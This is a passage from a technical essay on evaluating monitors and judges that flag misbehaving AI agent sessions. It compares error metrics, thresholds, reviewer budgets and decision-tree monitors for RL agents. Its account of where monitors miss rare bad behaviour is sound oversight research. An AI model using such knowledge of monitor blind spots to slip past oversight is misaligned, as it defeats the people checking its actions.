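How much an error matters can also vary from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A monitor of agents could similarly use a lower threshold for a command that deletes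 a production database than for one that deletes a temporary file.

These thresholds require accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't provide. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Ling and Sheng describe a method that needs only a good ranking, which is to try different thresholds on labelled data held out from training and keep the one with the lowest total error, weighting each error by its severity.

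Suppose raising the monitor's threshold would lower its recall from 0.90 to 0.70 and its false-positive rate from 0.02 to 0.001. Which threshold is better then depends on how much it matters to catch the extra cases that the lower one detects.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sessions flagged | 2,176 | 240 |
| Bad sessions among them | 180 | 140 |
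| Precision | 0.083 | 0.58 |
| Cost of reading all flags at $5 each | $10,880 | $1,200 |

The lower threshold finds 40 more bad sessions for an extra $9,680, or about $242 each. It is the better choice if a missed bad session costs $500, but not if it costs $100. The lower threshold has the higher balanced accuracy in either case.

Medical statisticians have a version of Youden's index that takes costs into account. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* gives it as

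recall + R × specificity, where R = (net cost of a false alarm / net benefit of a catch) × (1 − π) / π.

When R is 1, this index ranks thresholds in the same order as balanced accuracy. In the running example, R is about 5 if a missed session costs $500 and about 26 if it costs $100, so specificity should count for much more than recall. The paper gives screening for a rare disease as a case for favouring specificity. Smits disagrees and considers J suitable for such screening, because a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, which makes a false alarm less serious.

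Smits also argues that a decision-maker needs only a general sense of which error is worse, not an exact ratio. That may be too optimistic when bad behaviour is rare. An operator who knows only that misses are worse could reasonably choose a ratio of 10 or 500, which would set the threshold at 9% or 0.2%.

Reviewers' time may determine which threshold to use before costs do. Suppose they can read 500 sessions. If they read a random 500 of the 2,176 sessions flagged at the lower threshold, they will find about 41 bad ones. At the higher threshold, they can read all 240 flagged sessions and find 140. If the monitor gives each session a score, they can find even more by reading the 500 highest-scoring sessions.

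A fixed reading budget is simple to run, but it doesn't adjust when the agents change. Reviewers will still read 500 sessions if the agents improve and fewer of those sessions are bad, and they will miss some sessions worth reading if the agents get worse. The probability that the last session within the budget is bad helps show whether the budget is reasonable. If it is 5%, stopping there makes sense only if catching one bad session is worth reading at most 20 sessions.

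Operators can use a monitor's error rates to estimate in advance how many alerts they will have to handle. At an attack rate of 2%, the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise between 15 and 324 alerts per 1,000 sessions, depending on the detector and its decision rule.

### Two judges with different errors

Collot and colleagues tested two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 violated a policy, a prevalence of 8.3%. The choice between the judges depends heavily on the relative weight a metric implicitly gives to misses and false alarms.

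| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because it has higher balanced accuracy. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Balanced accuracy ranks A higher because, at this prevalence, it counts a miss as much as about 11 false alarms. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so it ranks B higher.

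If the same judges monitored 100,000 sessions of which 0.1% were bad, A would catch about 76 of the 100 bad sessions and raise about 14,500 false alarms. B would catch about 57 and raise about 7,500. A would now raise about 360 more false alarms for each extra bad session it caught. It would still have the higher balanced accuracy, because that metric would now count one miss as heavily as 999 false alarms. But if each flag takes five minutes to check, reviewers would spend about 30 hours for each extra bad session A caught.

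Judge A is still the better choice if a miss is more than 360 times as bad as a false alarm. This could be true of a monitor that blocks actions before they run, if a false alarm only makes the agent try another route and a miss could destroy data. It could also be true if a second, more careful monitor checks the flags before any person reads them. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates as the monitor in the running example checks the 2,176 sessions that monitor flagged. If the two monitors' mistakes were independent, about 202 sessions would remain flagged, of which 162 would be bad, a precision of 80%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the second monitor is more likely to flag a harmless session if the first one did.

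When the goal is to compare how often different models misbehave, as Collot and colleagues intend, the choice between A and B depends on the prevalence of violations. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, A needs fewer responses than B to detect a given difference only if violations make up more than about 7% of responses. At a prevalence of 8.3%, A needs about 2% fewer responses than B, but at 0.1% it needs about 14% more.

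Collot and colleagues' other example is less favourable to balanced accuracy. Of 1,000 responses, 200 were violations. The first judge caught 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and the second caught 40 with none. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.61 against 0.60. But by the same sample-size formula, the second judge needs about a quarter fewer responses to compare models, even at this prevalence of 20%. At the same rates, if 200 of 100,000 sessions were bad, the first judge would catch 50 of them and raise about 2,500 false alarms, while the second would catch 40 and raise none.

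The cautious judge raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 800 harmless responses, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, it would raise several hundred false alarms in 100,000 sessions. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision and raise more false alarms, and they recommend also checking the full confusion matrix.

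## What do F1, the Matthews coefficient and the areas under the curves measure instead?

Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) take precision into account. AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a monitor's scores rank sessions, without requiring a chosen threshold. Researchers have recommended each of these four metrics for rare positives, and much of their disagreement is about whether a metric should change with prevalence.

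### F1, MCC and the geometric mean

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It measures how closely the set of flagged sessions matches the set of bad ones. A harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of its two numbers, so high recall can't make up for very low precision. The monitor in the running example has an F1 of 360 / 2,376, or 0.15.

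F-beta is a version of F1 for people who consider one kind of error worse than the other:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

With β = 2, a miss counts as much as four false alarms, and the running monitor scores 0.30. With β = 0.5, a false alarm counts as much as four misses, and it scores 0.10.

F1 doesn't count true negatives. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.90 whether it correctly passes 10,000 negatives or none. This is convenient when nobody can count the negatives, as in a web search. But F1 also depends on which class is called positive. In another of the paper's examples, swapping the two labels changes F1 from 0.73 to 0.98, although the classifier's decisions stay the same.

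MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the labels and the monitor's verdicts, with both coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags at random scores 0 on average. For a monitor that never flags, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which the software library scikit-learn reports as 0. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, rewrite MCC in terms of Youden's J, the prevalence π and the share of sessions flagged, q:

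MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))).

A monitor's MCC equals its J when it flags as many sessions as are bad. The running monitor flags 2.2% of sessions when only 0.2% are bad, so its MCC is 0.27, while its J is 0.88.

The geometric mean of recall and specificity, or G-mean, is √(TPR × (1 − FPR)). It is close to balanced accuracy when the two rates are similar but lower when they differ, and it is zero for a monitor that never flags. This makes it useful for finding monitors that do badly on one class. However, a usable monitor of rare behaviour has a specificity close to 1, so its G-mean is roughly the square root of its recall and barely reflects false alarms.

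For the running monitor, only F1 and MCC change with prevalence.

| Prevalence | F1 | MCC | G-mean | Balanced accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.2% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

*How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?* (Straube and Krell, 2014) sorts metrics this way for neuroscientists, whose "agents" are people, animals or machines that tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Straube and Krell held an agent's recall at 0.9 and its specificity at 0.7 while varying the ratio of the two classes. Accuracy, F1, MCC and mutual information changed with the ratio, while balanced accuracy, G-mean, AUROC and d′ (a measure of sensitivity from psychology) stayed the same. Straube and Krell prefer the stable metrics because the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

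Another test used an agent that gives the same answer every time. Balanced accuracy and MCC correctly scored it the same as guessing, while F1 and G-mean scored it differently from guessing. Stability under changing prevalence and a fixed score for uninformative answers are therefore separate properties, because G-mean has only the first and MCC has only the second.

### MCC or balanced accuracy?

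In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman argued for MCC over F1 and accuracy. They argued for it over balanced accuracy in a 2021 paper with Niklas Tötsch, and in 2023 they proposed it as a replacement for AUROC.

The Matthews coefficient is high only if four rates are all high: recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. High balanced accuracy guarantees that recall and specificity are high, along with at least one of the other two. When bad behaviour is rare, the guarantee about the other two adds little, because negative predictive value is high anyway. If 0.2% of cases are bad, it is 0.998 even for a program that never flags.

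Chicco and colleagues give an example much like the running monitor. A test has a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, and one person in 1,000 in the population is ill. The test's J is 0.94, but its precision is about 0.02 and its MCC only 0.136. They warn against concluding that the test is nearly random, because a person who tests positive is 19 times as likely to be ill as someone picked at random from the population. They recommend J for measuring how far a test is from random guessing. If a student copies the correct answers to half the questions in a yes-or-no exam and guesses the rest, J is 0.5 on average, however many of the correct answers are "yes", but MCC can be quite different.

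Defenders of balanced accuracy object that MCC values from different test sets are not comparable. A table in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this as a drawback of MCC and comparability as a strength of balanced accuracy. Chicco and colleagues agree, and give an example in which classifier A has a recall and specificity of 0.7 and classifier B has 0.8 for both. If A's developers test it on data that are half positive and B's developers test theirs on data that are 5% positive, A's MCC is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, although B is better on both classes. B's MCC would be 0.6 on A's data.

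MCC's dependence on prevalence is a serious problem for test sets of agent behaviour, where prevalence often depends on how many attacks someone chose to plant. Chicco and colleagues say that if a test set's prevalence is arbitrary, it may be best to ignore MCC. But the problem is easy to fix, because their formula gives MCC at any prevalence from recall and the false-positive rate. A developer whose test set contains equal numbers of good and bad examples can calculate that the monitor's MCC would be 0.27 at a prevalence of 0.2%, as long as its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

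*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) makes a different objection, that when two classifiers have the same J, MCC is arbitrarily higher for the one whose decisions are more lopsided. The difference is less arbitrary for monitors of rare behaviour. The flagged share q equals π × J + FPR, so if two monitors have the same J, the one that flags less has fewer false alarms. For example, the stricter monitor described earlier raises no false alarms and has the same J as the running monitor, but at a prevalence of 0.2% its MCC is 0.94, while the running monitor's is 0.27.

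MCC is also better than J for choosing a monitor to compare how often agents misbehave, although Collot and colleagues recommend J for this purpose. The quantity q(1 − q) / J² in the earlier sample-size formula equals π(1 − π) / MCC², so at a given prevalence the monitor with the highest MCC needs the fewest sessions. The developer needs to calculate MCC at the prevalence expected in the agents being compared, not the prevalence in the labelled test set.

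MCC is less useful for choosing a threshold when we know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the earlier example of two thresholds for the running monitor, MCC is 0.27 at the lower threshold and 0.64 at the higher one. Choosing by MCC therefore means picking the higher threshold, even when misses are so harmful that the lower one would do less harm overall.

### AUROC, AUPRC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

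A monitor that scores sessions has a different confusion matrix at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen bad session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = (number of pairs in which the bad session scores higher + ½ × number of ties) / (number of pairs).

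AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one bad and one harmless session, in which the bad session gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average. A monitor that only answers yes or no produces many ties, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Developers usually estimate it by average precision:

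AP = Σ (Rₘ − Rₘ₋₁) × Pₘ,

where Pₘ and Rₘ are precision and recall at the m-th highest distinct score, and R₀ is 0. This is roughly the precision a reviewer would find on reaching a typical bad session while reading from the highest score down. For random scores it is about equal to the prevalence.

Suppose the running monitor gives every session one of three scores, so that its two thresholds come from the same scale.

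| Score | Share of bad sessions | Share of harmless sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 70% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 20% | 1.9% |
| Low | 10% | 98% |

The classifier's AUROC is 0.947 at any prevalence, but its average precision changes with prevalence. At a prevalence of 50%, precision is 0.999 for the high scores, 0.978 for high and medium scores together, and 0.5 for all sessions, so average precision is 0.94. At 0.2%, those precisions are 0.58, 0.083 and 0.002, and average precision falls to 0.43. That is still a good result, because random scores would get about 0.002. Baygin and colleagues found a similar drop with simulated scores. When they repeated every negative 99 times, AUROC stayed at 0.866 but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

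The area under the precision-recall curve can also depend on how it is calculated. Some software joins the points with straight lines, which can overstate the area when there are few distinct scores. After Baygin and colleagues rounded their scores to seven values, average precision was 0.230 and the straight-line area was 0.412. An LLM monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 7 could produce the same discrepancy.

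Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures how much bad behaviour a monitor catches without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. For a chosen limit α, it is

recall at α = the highest TPR among thresholds where FPR ≤ α.

The three-score monitor's recall is 0.70 when the false-positive rate is limited to 0.1% and 0.90 when it is limited to 2%. Like AUROC, recall at a fixed limit doesn't depend on prevalence, but it describes the part of the ROC curve that an operator would use. About 98% of the curve's width lies beyond a false-positive rate of 2%, where the monitor would raise more than 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. However, small limits require many harmless test sessions. With 1,000 of them, a limit of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so one unusual session can determine the result.

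### Is AUPRC better than AUROC when positives are rare?

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC curves can mislead people when positives are rare. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, one of which placed more of its positives at the very top of the ranking. They tested both on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one point on its ROC curve, the classifier that was weaker at the top caught 500 positives with 160 false alarms in the balanced test and 1,600 in the unbalanced test, so its precision fell from about 76% to 24%. The ROC curves looked the same in both tests, but the precision-recall curves showed the fall in precision and which classifier was better at the top.

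They then re-examined programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. In one test, 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054, while MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, and an AUROC of 0.772. Which of the two programs looks better therefore depends on the metric.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is better whenever positives are rare. Their Theorem 1 writes both metrics as averages over the scores t of the bad sessions:

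AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)].

F(t) is the firing rate, the share of all sessions that score above t. The second equation follows from Bayes' theorem, by which precision at a threshold is 1 − (1 − π) × FPR / F. AUROC gives the false-positive rate the same weight at every threshold, while AUPRC divides it by the firing rate, so false positives count more at high thresholds, where the firing rate is low. In the running example the firing rate is 0.24% at the higher threshold and 2.18% at the lower one, so AUPRC gives the same false-positive rate about nine times as much weight at the higher threshold.

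Theorem 2 applies this to individual mistakes. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a bad case ranked immediately below a harmless one. According to the theorem, correcting any mistake by swapping the two cases raises AUROC by the same amount, but a swap higher up the ranking raises AUPRC more. Suppose a monitor ranks 1,000 sessions and the two bad ones come 2nd and 100th. Moving the 2nd session to 1st raises average precision from 0.26 to 0.51, while moving the 100th to 99th adds only 0.0001. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.0005, because it corrects one of the 1,996 pairs of a bad and a harmless session.

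The AUPRC part of the theorem describes a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Moving a bad session from rank r + 1 to rank r raises average precision by

k / (P × r × (r + 1)),

where P is the number of bad sessions and k is how many of them rank at least as high as the one that moves. This gain usually shrinks down the list, but k can grow quickly where bad sessions cluster. If only the 5th, 6th and 8th sessions are bad, moving the 8th up one place gives an average precision of 0.321, while moving the 5th up gives 0.319. A monitor that gives its highest scores to hard negatives could produce a ranking like this.

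A reviewer who reads the highest-scoring alerts first and will run out of time before the end of the list wants a metric that gives extra weight to the top. If there is time to review 500 sessions out of 100,000, moving a bad session from 5,000th to 4,000th place makes no difference to the reviewer, but it raises AUROC substantially and AUPRC very little. If the number of sessions the reviewer can read is fixed at 500, the share of bad sessions in the top 500 is an even more direct measure. Average precision is more useful when that number is unknown or varies.

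McDermott and colleagues argue that when misses have serious consequences, a metric should favour correcting mistakes at low scores, however rare the positives are, because a monitor is most likely to miss positives with low scores. AUPRC instead favours correcting mistakes at high scores. When nobody knows how the model will be used, they see no reason to value one correction over another and recommend AUROC.

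They also warn about using AUPRC when groups have different prevalences. Their Theorem 3 shows that if positives are rare enough in one group, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC worsened the ranking within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but supported the theory where prevalences differed more. If a company used AUPRC to choose one monitor for several agents, most of the improvement might go to the agent that misbehaves most often.

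McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't justify AUPRC, because a hospital and a fraud team may face the same prevalence and need opposite things from a ranking. But rarity does affect how much the choice between AUPRC and AUROC matters. At a prevalence of 0.2%, AUPRC gives false positives nine times as much weight at the running monitor's higher threshold as at its lower one. At a prevalence of 50%, the firing rates at the two thresholds are 35% and 46%, so false positives get only about 1.3 times as much weight at the higher one.

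*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence of this. It ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets, most of them fairly balanced, and even the two metrics that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. Only four datasets had a prevalence below 1%, but on those, many pairs of metrics had low correlations and often disagreed about the best model.

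### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Siblini and colleagues, who work at the payments company Worldline, wanted to know whether a fraud detector had become worse or fraud had simply become rarer. Average precision falls in both cases. Their solution is to calculate precision as if the test set had a chosen reference prevalence, π₀:

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

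Using adjusted precision in the formula for average precision gives the average precision expected at π₀. If half the test sessions are bad and π₀ is 0.2%, each false positive counts 499 times, and the three-score monitor's average precision falls from 0.94 to 0.43. The same adjustment works for F1.

Earlier researchers had done this by randomly discarding cases until the test set had the desired prevalence, then averaging over many repetitions. On a set of card payments with 0.17% fraud, Siblini and colleagues got almost the same values from their formula as from 1,000 rounds of discarding. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) makes a similar correction to compare an intensive-care warning system on two hospital datasets, multiplying the number of false alarms in one of them so that both have the same prevalence.

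The choice of π₀ affects which model ranks best. On the four datasets with very rare positives, setting π₀ to 50% made the adjusted metrics rank models more like AUROC than like the original AUPRC. Siblini and colleagues therefore recommend a realistic value, such as the historical average prevalence when tracking a system over time. For evaluation before deployment, they suggest the lowest prevalence the operator expects, which gives the worst-case performance.

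Adjusted precision is still unreliable when the test set has too few harmless sessions. Suppose a test has 500 bad and 500 harmless sessions, and the monitor gives a high score to 350 of the bad ones. If it gives no harmless session a high score, adjusted precision at 0.2% prevalence is 100%. One false alarm reduces it to 41%, and two reduce it to 26%. The true figure for the three-score monitor is 58%, but a test with so few harmless sessions can't reliably distinguish 58% from any of these results.

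### Matching the metric to the decision

Recent guidance mostly starts from what the user will do with the classifier. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide for medical image analysis, describes balanced accuracy, MCC and expected cost as suitable for unbalanced classes if the test set has the same prevalence as the population of interest. Collot and colleagues want a metric for LLM judges that ignores prevalence, treats both classes equally and gives the same result if the labels are swapped. F1 and AUPRC fail these conditions. AUROC meets them but needs scores, which many judges don't provide.

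Baygin and colleagues recommend average precision for finding rare positives, reported with the value expected from random scores. For screening where misses are costly, they recommend recall at a threshold chosen in advance, along with precision at the prevalence expected in use. For balanced decisions, they accept MCC or balanced accuracy.

They also compared ways of choosing a threshold on one set of simulated scores with a prevalence of 10%, using a measure of loss that counted a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. They chose each threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The threshold with the best F1 had a loss of 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 308 for the one with the best J and 274 for one chosen to give a recall of at least 0.95. The threshold with the lowest loss on the first half had a loss of 279.5 on the second, so choosing directly by loss didn't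 guarantee the best result on new data. F1 did badly here because misses counted so heavily, and it could do well if false alarms were the main concern.

| Metric | Changes with prevalence? | Needs a threshold? | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, Youden's J | No | Yes | Comparing monitors tested at different prevalences |
| G-mean | No | Yes | Finding monitors that fail on one class |
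| F1, F-beta | Yes | Yes | Judging a set of flags when true negatives are unknown or unimportant |
| MCC | Yes | Yes | Comparing monitors at one stated prevalence when precision matters |
| AUROC | No | No | Comparing rankings when the use is unknown |
| AUPRC, average precision | Yes | No | Comparing rankings that reviewers read from the top |
| Average precision at a stated prevalence | No, once the reference prevalence is fixed | No | Predicting ranking quality in use, or tracking it as prevalence changes |
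| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | No | Set by the chosen rate | Comparing monitors under a limit on false alarms |

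## How does a decision tree's accuracy change with its depth?

Developers have to decide how complicated to make a monitor. For a decision tree, this mostly means choosing its depth, which is the largest number of yes-or-no tests a case can go through before the tree classifies it. A deeper tree is nearly always more accurate on the data used to grow it, but the gain on new cases is less certain, and people find a deep tree harder to read.

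### How a tree grows

The usual algorithm starts with all the labelled cases in one group. It tries every available question and splits the group in two using the one that best separates bad cases from harmless ones. It repeats this within each new group until the group contains only one kind of case or the tree reaches its size limit. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree gives every case in a leaf the most common label there. Developers usually set a size limit because learning algorithms can produce over-complex trees that generalise badly, according to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*.

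A common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of bad cases in the group. It is 0 if all the cases are of one kind and 0.5 if half are bad. Suppose a developer has 3,500 bad cases and 18,000 harmless ones, which gives an impurity of 0.27. One question puts 12,000 harmless cases in one group and everything else in another. The first group has an impurity of 0 and the second 0.47, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.21. The algorithm calculates this average for every possible question and picks the question with the lowest.

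This method is called greedy because it chooses the best question at each point and never changes it later. According to an older edition of the scikit-learn guide, trees are grown this way because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Greedy growth can overlook questions that help only in combination. For example, suppose a command is bad if it targets the live system during a test or the test system during a release, and all four combinations of target and task are equally common. Two questions, one about the target and one about the task, classify every command correctly, but neither reduces impurity on its own. A greedy algorithm may therefore begin with an irrelevant question and need extra depth.

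Each question splits one group into two, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves. That limit is 8 leaves at depth 3, 256 at depth 8, 1,024 at depth 10 and more than a million at depth 20. Real trees usually have far fewer, because many branches end early and every leaf needs at least one training case.

Splitting a leaf never increases the number of errors on the training data, because each new leaf takes its own majority label. Plain accuracy on those data therefore can't fall as the tree gets deeper, but balanced accuracy can. Suppose a leaf holds ten bad cases and nine harmless ones, so the tree flags all of them and makes nine errors, all false alarms. A split then produces one leaf with six bad and four harmless cases, and another with four bad and five harmless. The tree now makes eight errors, of which four are false alarms and four are misses. If harmless cases are five times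 as common as bad ones in the full training data, each miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as five false alarms, so the split makes balanced accuracy worse. Giving the two classes equal total weight during training prevents this.

### Depth and accuracy on new cases

Adding depth to a decision tree often brings diminishing returns in accuracy on new cases. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (2024) compared greedy trees with trees optimised as a whole, using 109 datasets. Greedy trees with no depth limit had the highest average accuracy on new cases, but they were only marginally more accurate than optimised trees limited to five levels, and were five times as large. Some of a greedy tree's depth therefore probably makes up for poorly chosen questions near the top.

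These are averages of plain accuracy, though, and when bad behaviour is rare, a marginal gain in accuracy can mean far fewer false alarms.

How much depth helps also depends on the task. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained trees of depth 2 to 9 to imitate a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Ordinary trees chose the same action as the controller about equally often at every depth, and all except the tree of depth 3 earned the maximum reward. The study also tested soft trees, which blend the answers from different branches instead of following only one. The soft tree that imitated the controller most accurately had a depth of 9, but only those of depth 2 to 5 and depth 7 earned the maximum reward.

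### Three agents and the questions their trees could ask

Trees can also evaluate an agent's actions instead of choosing them. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software* (Carmel and Katz, 2024; preprint 2023) uses trees this way to retrain Aurora and the traffic-light and Snake agents. An earlier paper that Katz co-wrote, *Scenario-assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022), proposed a related idea, bringing rule-based models into training. With trees, an engineer only has to mark examples of bad behaviour, and the algorithm searches for the rule.

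Carmel and Katz use a set of templates, which they call a grammar, to generate every question that a tree may contain. They wrote different grammars for different kinds of agent.

| | Aurora | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | Network measurements from the last ten time steps | 80 flags showing whether cars occupy each of ten segments in eight lanes | 12 flags for the apple's position, nearby obstacles and the snake's direction |
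| **Undesirable action** | Slowing down when the network is in good condition | Giving empty lanes a green light while other lanes are jammed | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby |
| **Questions** | Single measurements, differences and averages, and the action | Single segments, differences between neighbours, averages near the junction, and the action | Single flags, whether two flags for the same direction match, and the action |
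| **Bad pairs in training** | About 11,000 | About 14,000 | About 3,500 |
| **Harmless pairs in training** | About 11,000 | About 82,000 | About 18,000 |

Differences and averages suit Aurora and the traffic lights because neighbouring entries in the state are related. Aurora's measurements shift by one place at each time step, and cars move from one segment to the next. In Snake, the flag for an apple above the snake is closely related to the flag for an obstacle above but barely related to the flag for an apple to its right, so the Snake grammar compares flags for the same direction.

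A good grammar can make a tree much shallower. For example, checking whether four segments of a lane are all empty takes four tests on single segments but only one on their average.

### The accuracies

The preprint gives plain accuracy for Aurora and balanced accuracy for the other two agents. The two measures are nearly the same for Aurora because it had about equal numbers of bad and harmless pairs. The last column below shows what precision would be if 1% of pairs were bad and the tree made errors at the same rate in both classes.

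| Agent and grammar | Depth | Accuracy or balanced accuracy | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aurora | 9 | Over 99.5% | At least 0.67 |
| Traffic lights | 10 | Over 99% | At least 0.50 |
| Traffic lights, with Snake's grammar | 20 | 98% | 0.33 |
| Snake, top three levels only | 3 | 94.8% | 0.16 |
| Snake, full tree | 8 | 99.92% | 0.93 |

The two traffic-light trees show that depth can't fully make up for unsuitable questions. Snake's grammar allowed questions comparing the second segment of one lane with the second segment of another, but no direct question about how full a lane was. The tree built with it was twice as deep as the one built with the traffic grammar and still less accurate. Carmel and Katz also grew a Snake tree with the traffic grammar, and again got a deeper and less accurate tree. Its first question was whether the average of two of the apple flags was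 zero, a roundabout way of checking whether the apple was above the snake or to its right.

Only the Snake results compare two depths with the same grammar and data. The depth-3 tree is the top three levels of the depth-8 tree, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the five lower levels.

### What the extra depth buys in Snake

The five extra levels raise balanced accuracy by only about five percentage points, but they reduce the combined error rate from 5.2% to 0.08%, a factor of 65. If errors are equally common in both classes, 100,000 pairs with a prevalence of 1% would give these results:

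| | Depth 3 | Depth 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad pairs caught, out of 1,000 | 948 | 999 |
| False alarms, out of 99,000 harmless pairs | 5,148 | 79 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.93 |

At the running example's prevalence of 0.2%, precision would rise from 0.04 to 0.71. At the training data's prevalence of about 16%, it would rise only from 0.78 to nearly 1. Someone who looked only at the training data could therefore conclude the short tree was good enough.

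The preprint doesn't give separate error rates for the two classes, and the short tree's precision depends heavily on them. Its balanced accuracy is 94.8%, so at 1% prevalence its precision could be as low as 0.09, if it caught every bad pair, or as high as 1, if it raised no false alarms. The full tree's precision at that prevalence would be at least 0.86, however its errors were divided between the two classes.

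At least some of the short tree's errors are probably false alarms. One of its branches covers pairs where the direction and the apple's position match on "down" but the direction and the action don't. Carmel and Katz describe these pairs as "mostly" undesirable. They include a snake that was moving down towards an apple and turned away, which is usually bad. They also include a snake that was moving left and turned down when the apple was above it and to the right. That snake wasn't heading for the apple, so its turn doesn't count as undesirable.

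Obstacles are another likely source of false alarms. Turning away from the apple is harmless if something is in the way, but questions about obstacles appear only in the deeper levels of the tree. Carmel and Katz suggest this is because obstacles were rarely nearby. A greedy algorithm picks questions that sort many cases first, so it tends to leave rare exceptions until late. A depth limit can therefore remove the questions that separate bad behaviour from hard negatives, the harmless cases that resemble it. If the snake later played on a more crowded board, the short tree would probably raise more false alarms.

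### Depth and readability

Carmel and Katz wanted the trees to show engineers what the agent was doing wrong, as well as flag it. They acknowledge that deeper trees are generally more accurate but harder to read. They found the depth-10 traffic-light tree too hard to interpret as a whole, so they started with its top three levels, which already linked a green light to whether cars were waiting near the junction. At depth 5, they found a clearer path that checked one lane after another for cars waiting without a green light.

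For Snake, three levels were enough to reveal part of the rule. The tree checks whether the snake's direction and action flags have the same value for "down", then for "right", then for "up". Exactly one of the four direction flags is set, and the same is true of the action flags, so if three pairs match, the fourth does too. The snake is then going straight on, and the tree correctly does not flag the action. If the grammar had included a single test for going straight on, the tree would have needed one level for this instead of three, and could have used the other two for tests about the apple and obstacles.

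Aurora's tree showed roughly where the boundary between good and bad behaviour lay. If the agent was not slowing down, the tree never flagged the action. Another path required four of the ten recent measurements to be below 1.195 and an average of three to be below 1.2. The tree recovered the labelling rule's limit almost exactly, since that rule used 1.2 for all ten measurements. Checking only some of the ten was probably enough because successive measurements tend to be similar.

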